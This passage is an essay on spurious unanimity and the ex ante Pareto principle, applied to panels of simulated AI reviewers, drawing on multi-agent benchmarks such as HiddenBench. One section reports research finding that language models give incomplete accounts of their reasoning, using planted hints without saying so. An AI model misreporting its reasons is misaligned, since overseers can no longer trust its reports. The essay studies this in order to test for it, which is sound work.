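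Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. With probability 1, a single exchange leads both people to the belief that direct sharing would have given them. Evidence stays hidden only if different observations lead to exactly the same probability. Suppose that 50.2 percent of delivered connectors were of the first type. An agent who knew that the customer had ordered that type would say 50.2 percent, and one who knew that the customer had ordered the other would say 49.8 percent, so a listener could infer the order from the figure. If both round to 50 percent, the listener can no longer do so. Simulated reviewers are likely to answer in round numbers, so the problem could be much more common on a panel than in the theorem.

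Chu and Shen tested this with language models. In one task, the agents had to decide whether a product met an order's requirements for connector, capacity and temperature. Combining their separate probabilities by the formula for independent evidence gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications themselves to a model gave it in all 60. In another task, three agents each saw an independent reading from a sensor that was right 70 percent of the time, and combining their probabilities gave exactly the belief that all the readings supported. The formula assumes that once the right answer is known, one piece of evidence gives no information about the others. That is true of the sensors but not of the two surveys, because if the aquifer does refill and snowmelt is not the source, the river must be. Applied to A's and B's reports of 18 percent, the formula would put the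 chance of a dry aquifer at only about 31 percent. A and B reached 100 percent because each knew which survey the other had read and could work out its result from the reported figure. A designer who cannot rely on reviewers being able to do this should have them exchange the facts.

### Disagreement that sharing cannot remove

All of these results assume a common prior. Suppose the two duellists have the same information about the pistols and each other's aim, but each is confident that he will win. The first puts his own chance of winning at 85 percent, and the second puts it at 15 percent. Neither learns anything from hearing the other's figure, because the other's confidence does not rest on evidence. They can keep repeating these figures without changing them, and it can be common knowledge that both want to fight.

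If the two camps who want the bridge started from priors of 90 and 10 percent, reading one complete file of evidence together would bring their estimates closer but might leave both votes unchanged.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, offers a procedure for agents who do not start with a common prior. They exchange their estimates, and each rules out states that do not fit what the others have said. They continue until their remaining beliefs could have come from a common prior, and then use that prior to reach approximate agreement. In the worst case, the number of bits that *N* agents must exchange to agree on *M* questions to within ε grows at least as fast as

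M × N² × log(1/ε)

so a panel of 1,000 could need 10,000 times as much communication as a panel of 10. The procedure also depends on having something left to rule out. Two duellists who have no private evidence cannot narrow down the states by talking, so it is hard to see how it could reconcile them.

### Whether groups share what they know

Groups often fail to share evidence even where sharing would work in theory. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, a design that Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in the group knows certain facts that favour a worse option. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, and together these show that another option is better. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a meta-analysis of such experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). Groups discussed the facts everyone had much more than those only one member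 had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels ready and is reached by a bridge, that East Town has shelter and is reached through a tunnel, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Each of these facts means much less alone, but the first two together rule out West City and the last two rule out East Town,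 which leaves only North Hill.

Across 15 models, groups with the facts divided among their members chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single models that had all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Human accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had every fact. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when it had every fact.

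The starting scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the team kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually failed without discussion and solved with full information. But this selection does not explain why discussion helped so little. Groups of three improved by 35 percentage points when they talked, and groups of seven by less than 1 point.

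The models could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1's agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7 percent. Including one adversarial agent in a group of four roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent.

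Newer models have the same difficulty. Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43 percent on HiddenBench after a discussion with fixed turns and 95 percent when given all the facts. They added a controller that detects repetition and early consensus, then chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask for. Average accuracy across 12 models rose from 26 to 83 percent, which was higher than with full information and no discussion. Judging from the reported scores, the controller and the baselines seem to have run on different numbers of trials, so the margin is approximate. Of the controller's four kinds of request, asking the agent that had said least for its facts helped most.

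*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used real contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code to compare giving one model the smallest set of facts needed for a decision with dividing that set among several models. Across eight models, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points. The rate fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. Some of the loss was easy to avoid. Raising the message limit for GPT-5.5 agents from 32 to 128 tokens increased success on two sets of legal tasks from 55 to 79 percent.

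More discussion can also make decisions worse. Park, Jeong and colleagues tested agents on tax problems and gave background documents to those who held none of the necessary facts. The final decision was right 21 percent of the time when it drew on everyone's messages, and 69 percent when the researchers deleted those agents' messages.

A model that reads the pooled facts can also be misled by how many agents are credited with each one. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) used 60 decision problems with 12 facts each, varying which facts all four agents held and which only one did. The model making the decision gave extra weight to facts credited to several agents, although the researchers had simply assigned those facts to more of them. In the standard hidden-profile arrangement, removing or shuffling the credits raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. A panel's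 evidence file should therefore list each fact once, unless several reviewers observed it independently.

Imel and colleagues also warn against the opposite rule, which favours facts that few agents know. This rule works very well on HiddenBench because the useful facts there are always private. On the researchers' own test problems, where misleading facts could also be private, choosing the rarest facts was no better on average than choosing at random.

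### Rerunning a reviewer

The operator of a simulated panel can share evidence without relying on discussion, by copying every reviewer's evidence into every other reviewer's file and running them all again. The operator can also return a reviewer to her state before she read a particular survey, which a real person could not forget, and compare what she decides with and without it.

Existing experiments come close to this. Park, Jeong and colleagues froze a group's messages, removed or added some, and had a model redo only the final decision. Babu and colleagues tried each possible request from the same point in a discussion before continuing with one of them. Applying the method to a reviewer's own vote is a small further step.

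Two kinds of rerun are useful. In one, a reviewer receives the other side's evidence in addition to her own. In the other, she keeps her values but has to assume the other side's belief. The table gives the resulting expected value in each case, on the assumption that the disagreements about the duel and the bridge come from different priors and that the port's reviewers have read the two letters.

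| Reviewer | As she is | Assuming the other side's belief | With the other side's evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duel, first man | +0.10 | −4.10 | +0.10 |
| Port, first town's reviewer | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.06 |
| Bridge, traditionalist | +0.60 | −2.6 | +0.60 |
| Bridge, moderniser | +2.68 | +0.12 | +2.68 |
| New town, A | +0.09 | +0.09 | −4 |

Both reruns are needed because each misses a case that the other exposes. Exchanging beliefs exposes the spurious unanimity in the duel. It misses the town, where A and B are equally optimistic for different reasons, but adding evidence exposes that case. The moderniser would approve the bridge even on the traditionalists' forecast, so only the traditionalist's vote depends on the disagreement.

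The operator has to add evidence to what a reviewer already has. If the operator replaced A's survey with B's, A would rely on snowmelt instead of the river and still expect +0.09. Adding only one document can also miss the problem. In the version with ten possible sources of water and ten surveys, a reviewer who has read five surveys gives a dry aquifer a probability of 0.18 and still approves. She refuses only after reading the sixth, when the probability reaches 0.10/0.46 = 0.22. An operator who tested every pair of surveys would find nothing wrong, so at least one run should include the complete file.

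A complete file may be too long for the reviewer to use well. Chu and Shen gave a model a table of 1,024 entries and asked it about one of them. It answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when they let it reason for longer. A designer could test whether the reviewer can use the file by asking about particular facts in it before the vote.

Assigning beliefs can also distinguish the duellist who is 85 percent sure of winning from the one who thinks the odds are even but values victory at +1.7 and death at −1.5. Their votes alone can't distinguish them, even after both read the same new evidence, because it changes their calculations in the same proportions. But if both must assume a 50 percent chance of victory, the first expects −2 and refuses, while the second still expects +0.10. This works only if the model adopts the belief it is assigned. Because a model's own knowledge leaks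 into the people it plays, the operator should vary the assigned probability and check that the votes follow it.

### Voting in two steps

A designer could also separate beliefs from values in the vote itself. First, somebody settles a forecast of the plan's effects, with a probability for each state. Then each reviewer says how much she values the outcome in each state, and the designer uses the forecast to calculate each reviewer's expected value. The plan goes ahead only if every reviewer's expected value is above 0.

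This meets Mongin's demand that whoever decides for the group should use people's reasons for their preferences, not just the preferences themselves.

Neither the duel nor the port can pass the two-step vote, because no single belief makes either plan attractive to both reviewers. More generally, every plan that passes this vote also passes No-Betting Pareto, since the shared forecast is a belief under which everyone gains.

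The new town passes if the forecaster averages A's and B's beliefs, and fails if the forecaster reads both surveys. The two-step vote protects the panel from conflicting forecasts, but it does not pool evidence by itself.

In the second step, the designer has to ask for values rather than a new vote. If the designer only told the first duellist that his chance of winning was 50 percent and asked him to vote again, he might appear to accept the figure but go on believing that it was 85 percent. If the designer instead asks him how he values victory and death separately, the designer can use the shared forecast to calculate that the duel is worth −2 to him. This never separates values from forecasts perfectly, because an outcome such as "the residents have to leave the town" still contains uncertainties. One reviewer may imagine that the residents receive generous compensation, and another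 that they receive none.

This procedure also overrides people's wishes. The first duellist wants to fight, but the calculation counts him as opposed. That is easier to justify when the vote is meant as evidence that a plan is good than when it is meant as his consent. A designer who needs both evidence and consent should ask for both.

### Who makes the forecast

Whoever settles the forecast has considerable power over which plans pass. The bridge wins everyone's approval if the forecast chance of transformation is between 6.25 and 25 percent, and loses one camp's approval otherwise. The town passes if the forecast chance of a dry aquifer is below 20 percent. In a two-step vote, a planner may have to persuade only the forecaster, rather than every reviewer as in an ordinary vote. The planner should therefore not make the forecast, choose who makes it, or decide which documents the forecaster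 reads.

A designer could choose a forecaster by its record. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes PolyGym, a benchmark built from questions on the prediction market Polymarket. Every method tested on it works from the same fixed evidence, so differences in accuracy do not come from better searching. Success on such questions would still be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict the distant effects of an unprecedented plan.

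Sometimes a designer doesn't need to settle on one forecast. Once the reviewers have stated their values, she can calculate the range of forecasts under which they would all approve, and ask only whether the right forecast falls within it. In the town example, one forecaster could put the risk at 5 percent and another at 15 percent without changing the result. In the bridge example, anyone defending the plan would have to explain why transformation is unlikely but not almost impossible, and neither camp believes that.

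A shared forecast can also mislead every reviewer at once. Suppose a plan has a fatal flaw, and each of ten reviewers has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing it. The probability that at least one notices it and vetoes the plan is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. If they all rely instead on a forecaster who notices such flaws 70 percent of the time, the plan passes in 30 percent of cases instead of 3 percent, even though the forecaster is more than twice as likely as any single reviewer to notice the flaw.

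The ten vetoes do worse than a single forecaster when a plan is sound. If each reviewer wrongly sees a fatal flaw in 5 percent of sound plans, the ten vetoes block about 40 percent of them, while a single forecaster with the same false alarm rate blocks 5 percent. When one model plays every reviewer, the reviewers often notice or miss the same flaws, so separate forecasts protect the panel less than this calculation suggests.

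A cautious designer could require a plan to pass both an ordinary vote and a two-step vote. The duel would still fail the two-step vote, and so would the town if the forecaster had read both surveys. A reviewer who noticed something the forecaster had missed could still veto the plan in the ordinary vote. The drawback is that the ordinary vote would block some sound plans that the two-step vote would pass.

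### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The two-step vote relies on reviewers' reports of their values, and any exchange of beliefs relies on their reports of their probabilities. Language models' accounts of their own reasoning are not always complete. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that write out their reasoning often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it. In Lee and colleagues' study of invented and real products, the model denied knowing items that still affected its ratings.

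The experiment on credited facts suggests a better method than asking for explanations. Imel and colleagues changed the credits but not the facts, and the model's decisions changed, which showed that it favoured popular facts without relying on its own explanation. An operator can test a reviewer's stated reason in the same way. If she says she approves the town because of the river, the operator can rerun her with a survey showing that the river does not reach the aquifer. If she still approves, the river was at least not her only reason.

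Stated numbers allow a more precise check. The traditionalist says that he gives transformation a 10 percent chance, values it at −3, and values the barely touched community at +1, so he should expect +0.60 from the bridge. He should then accept a version of the plan that is worse for him by 0.5 in both states and refuse one that is worse by 0.7. If he accepts both or refuses both, he did not vote on the numbers he reported, and a two-step vote that used them would misrepresent his preferences.

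## When agreement for different reasons is sound

If the reruns confirm that each reviewer voted for the reasons she gave, and those reasons differ, the difference need not count against the plan. People often strike bargains for different reasons, and many of those bargains would hold however much more the parties learned.

### Differences of taste

Gilboa and colleagues begin their paper on No-Betting Pareto with such a bargain. Alice and Bob each have one apple and one banana. Alice likes an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes a banana as much as two apples, so they trade until Alice has both apples and Bob has both bananas. If each scores their favourite fruit at 2 and the other at 1, each person's total rises from 3 to 4.

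Alice and Bob's deal is mathematically the same as Ann and Bill's bet on the price of oil. The apple corresponds to a dollar paid only if oil is expensive, and the banana to a dollar paid only if it is not. Ann's belief that expensive oil is twice as likely as cheap oil has the same effect as Alice's taste for apples. Ann and Bill expect the same proportional gains as Alice and Bob. An observer who saw only the votes could not tell the two deals apart.

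Alice can like apples while Bob likes bananas, but the probability of expensive oil can't be both two thirds and one third. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a unanimous verdict is much less appealing if accepting it means conceding that somebody reasoned wrongly. They credit the contrast between trades based on different tastes and trades based on different beliefs to the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who used it in 1989 to argue that taxing financial trades might do little harm.

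The fruit trade also passes the three standards that the port failed. It involves no forecast, so averaging beliefs, pooling evidence or fully informing everyone would not change either vote.

### A bridge whose effects everyone knows

Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. In a second version of his bridge story, everyone knows the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. A group he calls the cynics wants the traditional way of life to end but doesn't want the poor to gain the convenience, perhaps because poor people who become better off will demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists want the convenience without the loss of tradition. Each group cares more about the effect it likes, so both support the bridge.

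Mongin applies the same argument here, because the two groups' reasons conflict again. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only because she has sided with one group, not because the vote was unanimous.

In an invented example, the cynics value the end of tradition at +3 and the convenience at −1, while the sentimentalists value them at −1 and +3. The bridge is worth +2 to each group and on any weighted average of their values, so an observer who compromises between the groups will agree with both. This differs from the case with uncertainty. In the duel, averaging the men's beliefs and values gave −2, so an observer who compromised between the men could disagree with both. An observer could still reject the bridge by combining the sentimentalists' view of tradition with the cynics' view of convenience, which gives −1 − 1 = −2, but neither group holds that combination of values.

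Whether the agreement is sound depends partly on whether values can be mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that tastes cannot be wrong, and a preference for apples is a taste. "The old way of life is worth keeping" sounds more like a judgement that someone could defend or get wrong. If such judgements can be mistaken, at least one group is mistaken about the bridge, and the case looks more like the oil bet. Otherwise, nobody has made an error.

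Gilboa and colleagues ask whether an observer should object to an agreement, while Mongin asks whether it obliges her to agree. He holds that tastes alone have little force, even when everybody shares them. He says his own taste for books would not justify spending more public money on libraries. He gives more weight to the principle that a change is good if it makes everyone better off, which could support the fruit trade. That principle less clearly supports the bridge, because the cynics' hopes and fears are largely about how other people will live.

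For a panel, agreement of this kind is at least safer than the original vote for the bridge, because no later discovery about the effects of the agreed option will show that one of its supporters loses from it.

### Agreement between rival doctrines

Several political philosophers value agreement that rests on different reasons, because they doubt that free people will ever agree on everything. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that John Rawls came to defend his principles of justice as ones that citizens could endorse despite deep religious, philosophical and moral differences. He called such agreement an *overlapping consensus*. For example, a believer might support religious freedom because she thinks forced worship is worthless to God, while an atheist might support it because he thinks people should run their own lives.

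These reasons cannot both be entirely right, since the believer's assumes that there is a God and the atheist's may assume that there is not. But both expect that under religious freedom people will worship or not as they choose. The camps who voted for the bridge under uncertainty expected different things from it, and one of them would soon be disappointed. Whether people disagree about what the plan will do therefore matters more than whether their reasons can all be true.

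Rawls also wanted citizens to argue about basic political questions from widely accepted facts and uncontroversial science, which leaves little room for a consensus that depends on rival forecasts. He contrasted an overlapping consensus with a mere truce, which each side would abandon if it became strong enough. Spurious unanimity is similarly fragile, though a change in information, rather than power, would end it.

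The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes *incompletely theorised agreements*, in which people agree on a particular case without agreeing on the theory behind it. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because they think we have duties to nature, others because they think rare species keep ecosystems stable, and others because they think an obscure plant may one day yield a medicine. The first reason is a value and the other two are beliefs about facts, but all three could be correct. If no plant ever yielded a medicine, only the people who had counted on one would have to reconsider their support.

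The vote for the bridge would also fit Sunstein's description, because the camps agree on a project and leave their theories aside. But much of his case for doing so is that people who will never settle their deepest questions still have to live together. People can study a forecast about a bridge now, and within a generation everyone will know whether it was right.

Gerald Gaus, a philosopher who wrote about how laws can be justified to everyone who must obey them, went further. On his *convergence* view, a rule is justified to the public if each person has sufficient reason of her own to accept it, even if nobody else shares that reason. He meant the reasons people would have after a reasonable amount of good thinking, which requires much less than full information. That would exclude careless mistakes, but a carefully considered forecast can still be wrong. So if the modernisers and the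 traditionalists have both thought carefully, Gaus's view could count the bridge as justified to both.

Gaus and Mongin conflict less directly than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Gaus asks when people may impose a rule on one another, and a rule that each person has reason to accept gives nobody grounds for complaint at the time. Mongin asks whether the group has reason to think the bridge is a good idea.

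### Whose judgement of the risk

The ex ante Pareto principle has a similar defence. People are entitled to run their own lives, including deciding which risks to take. An observer who overrules a risk that everybody wants to take seems to put her own judgement above theirs.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the classic objection that the principle extends people's authority from values to facts. An observer must take a person's values as given, because they are neither correct nor incorrect, but she can dispute the person's probabilities with evidence. Mongin and Pivato consider this objection too sweeping and put more weight on spurious unanimity.

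A defender could give up the claim about facts and keep a narrower one about risk. Doctors may be the ones to judge how likely a treatment is to fail, but the patient should decide how large a risk of failure is worth taking for a given benefit. If everyone accepts the same odds, the only question left is how much risk to take. Respect for people's own judgement should be most persuasive on that question, though the principle also faces its most direct challenge there.

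### Deciding as one would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless they are treated. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines and give it to both. The first leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second gives one boy excellent sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65. Each boy is equally likely to be the one with excellent sight.

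| | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected value for each boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The ex ante Pareto principle favours the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue against it as follows:

1. Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be lucky. She should then choose the equal medicine, because an extra 0.2 for Adam would not justify leaving Bill, who would be the worse off, with 0.15 less.
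2. If she knew that Bill would be lucky, she should choose the equal medicine for the same reason.
3. One of the boys will be lucky, so Teresa already knows which medicine she would choose with full information.
4. If someone knows that she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, she should rank them that way now.
5. Teresa should therefore choose the equal medicine, although the risky one is better in expectation for both boys.

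A guardian who knew only the odds would choose the risky medicine for either boy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that approval given in ignorance justifies very little. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she could not defend her choice to him by saying that his uninformed guardian had approved. That defense would also fail if she could easily have found out but had not bothered. In fact she cannot find out who will lose, but she can infer that fully informed guardians would disagree, and that she would side with the one whose boy was going to lose.

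This objection covers cases that Mongin's does not. Both guardians hold the same belief, and the boys' combined value is 1.65 whichever boy is lucky, compared with 1.6 under the equal medicine. The risky medicine would therefore pass all five of the economists' tests for spurious unanimity.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption, made in its first two steps, that Teresa should give priority to whoever ends up worse off. Someone who simply added up values would prefer the risky medicine in both states, and the fourth step would then imply that she should choose it.

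The fourth step is useful even to people who reject the first two. It needs no probabilities, so conflicting beliefs do not affect it. The duel totals −4 whoever wins, so an observer who adds up values should oppose it without asking who is the better shot. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend the principle to cases where one option might turn out worse than the other but could never turn out better. The port fits, because it totals 0 if either town gets it and −2 if the company abandons the project. The bridge under uncertainty is the reverse, with totals of 0 and +0.8, so the same observer should support building it. An observer who cared mainly about the worst off might get no verdict on the bridge, because she would oppose it if it transformed the community and might support it otherwise.

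The principle does not help with the new town, which is good for everyone if the aquifer refills and bad for everyone if it does not. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that their argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, or when everyone gains or loses together. The right choice then depends on which state is the true one, so somebody still has to pool the evidence.

They also consider whether a fair chance has value in itself. If it does, a full description of the outcome should mention that the boy who lost had an equal chance of winning. That chance might make the unequal result fair enough for Teresa to prefer the risky medicine, and the fourth step would then support her again.

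*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not completely defined. Frege's puzzle concerns a single thing that people know under two names. "Adam" and "the boy who will be unlucky" may refer to the same person, but the risky medicine is worth 0.825 in expectation to Adam and is certain to give the unlucky boy 0.65. The paper favours a reading on which, roughly, a plan counts as better for everyone only if it is better for them however we pick them out. The risky medicine does not meet that condition, so the principle would no longer recommend it.

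Adam and Bill are children, so their own wishes don't enter the argument. If they were adults who knew the odds and wanted the risky medicine, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa should give it to them out of respect for their autonomy. It isn't clear that following an imperfectly informed wish promotes anyone's autonomy. Autonomy also covers only the choices that a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa. They hold this conclusion tentatively, and they grant that if Adam and Bill had both hired Teresa to act in their expected interest, she might well have good reason to do what both wanted.

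### Outcomes that are never final

As a compromise, many economists apply the Pareto principle to outcomes but not to plans. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the group, but the group uses its own belief about which outcome a plan will bring. The two-step vote works similarly.

But people usually value an outcome, like a plan, for what they expect it to lead to. A reviewer who values "our town gets the port" has already guessed what a port will do to jobs, rents and traffic. If conflicting forecasts make unanimity about plans suspect, they should make unanimity about such outcomes suspect too. Mongin attributes this objection to the philosopher John Broome and to Hild, Jeffrey and Risse.

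In his chapter of the collection edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, Broome defines an outcome as a complete history of the world, so that it contains no uncertainty. He argues that disagreement about probabilities defeats the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects but not for complete histories. But no panel could vote on such outcomes, because a description of one would be infinitely long and nobody would know the outcome of an act until history had ended.

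Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2008), in *Preference Aggregation after Harsanyi*, show what can go wrong with shorter descriptions. Alice and Bob must decide together whether to have dessert, and the menu gives no details. Alice thinks there is a 25 percent chance of ice cream, which she values at −16, and a 75 percent chance of pie, which she values at +16. Bob thinks there is a 75 percent chance of ice cream, which he values at +16, and a 25 percent chance of pie, which he values at −32. Both prefer dessert, because its expected value is +8 for Alice and +4 for Bob, compared with 0 for having none.

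The group averages its members' probabilities and adds up their values. If the outcomes are ice cream and pie, each has a probability of 1/2, and the expected total is −8. The group could instead divide ice cream into chocolate (+68 to Alice, −136 to Bob) and vanilla (−100 to Alice, +320 to Bob). The averaged probabilities are then 5/16 for chocolate, 3/16 for vanilla and 1/2 for pie, and the expected total returns to +12.

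| Outcomes on the list | Alice, on the averaged belief | Bob, on the averaged belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert | +8 | +4 | +12 |
| Ice cream, pie | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Chocolate, vanilla, pie | +10.5 | +1.5 | +12 |

Alice and Bob, by their own beliefs, always value dessert at +8 and +4 respectively, however finely anyone describes it. Yet Hild and colleagues prove that the group's preference can go on reversing endlessly as the descriptions become more detailed. The separate figures for Alice and Bob, which follow from the example's numbers, imply that a two-step vote would reverse as well, with dessert passing, failing and passing again depending on how finely it is described.

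Hild and colleagues may be too pessimistic in concluding that combining beliefs and values separately looks hopeless in practice. The second reversal happened because Alice and Bob disagreed about which flavour they would get if the dessert was ice cream. If they had agreed on the chances of each flavour in that case, dividing ice cream into flavours would have left the total at −8. A designer therefore needs to divide an outcome only where the reviewers make different forecasts about what it contains, and doesn't need complete histories. Finding those places may take many questions, and she could miss some.

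The objection also affects differences of taste, because what looks like a taste may include a forecast, which can be wrong in a way that a taste cannot. Alice may prefer apples because she believes they are healthier, and Mongin's cynics dislike convenience for the poor partly because they predict political demands.

### Consent and a simulated vote

None of these arguments fully answers two real duellists who say the decision to fight is theirs. Whether their defence also applies to simulated duellists is a separate question, and the answer here is inferred from what philosophers have written about real people.

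When people vote tactically, as Mongin points out, the result is legitimate because they decided it, although it may not reflect what they prefer. An accurate simulation may show what a person would prefer, but its result lacks this legitimacy because the person has not decided anything.

Rawls argued from the principles people would agree to in an imagined original position. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related objection to this argument, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. What someone would accept may show that an arrangement is fair or reasonable, but it does not bind her as her own agreement would. Similarly, doctors may rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but they have to ask a patient who is awake, however confident they are of her answer.

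If this is right, a simulated yes is evidence of what someone would accept, but it is not that person's permission. Real duellists can waive the objection that their beliefs conflict, because they may take foolish risks with their own lives. A simulated vote is not a waiver, so the defence from self-determination fails for spurious agreement among simulated evaluators. The defence is most needed there, because conflicting forecasts weaken the vote as evidence that the plan is good.

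The operator of a panel is also in a worse position than Teresa, who knew no more than the guardians did. An operator who has every reviewer's forecast can see that the forecasts conflict and, in a case like the duel, that someone will lose. If the plan goes ahead, she cannot justify it to the loser by saying that his simulation approved, because she knew the approval depended on a forecast that contradicted another supporter's.

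Real people could give a simulation some authority by appointing it as their agent, much as they might give a relative power of attorney. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's exception for agents would then have some force. But the authority would come from the real appointment, and it would cover only matters that were the person's to decide and that she had agreed to delegate. Someone who lets a simulation vote for her on local planning has probably not agreed to let it bet her harbour against the next town's. An agent who learned that the other side was voting yes for the opposite reason would ordinarily be expected to tell her before voting.
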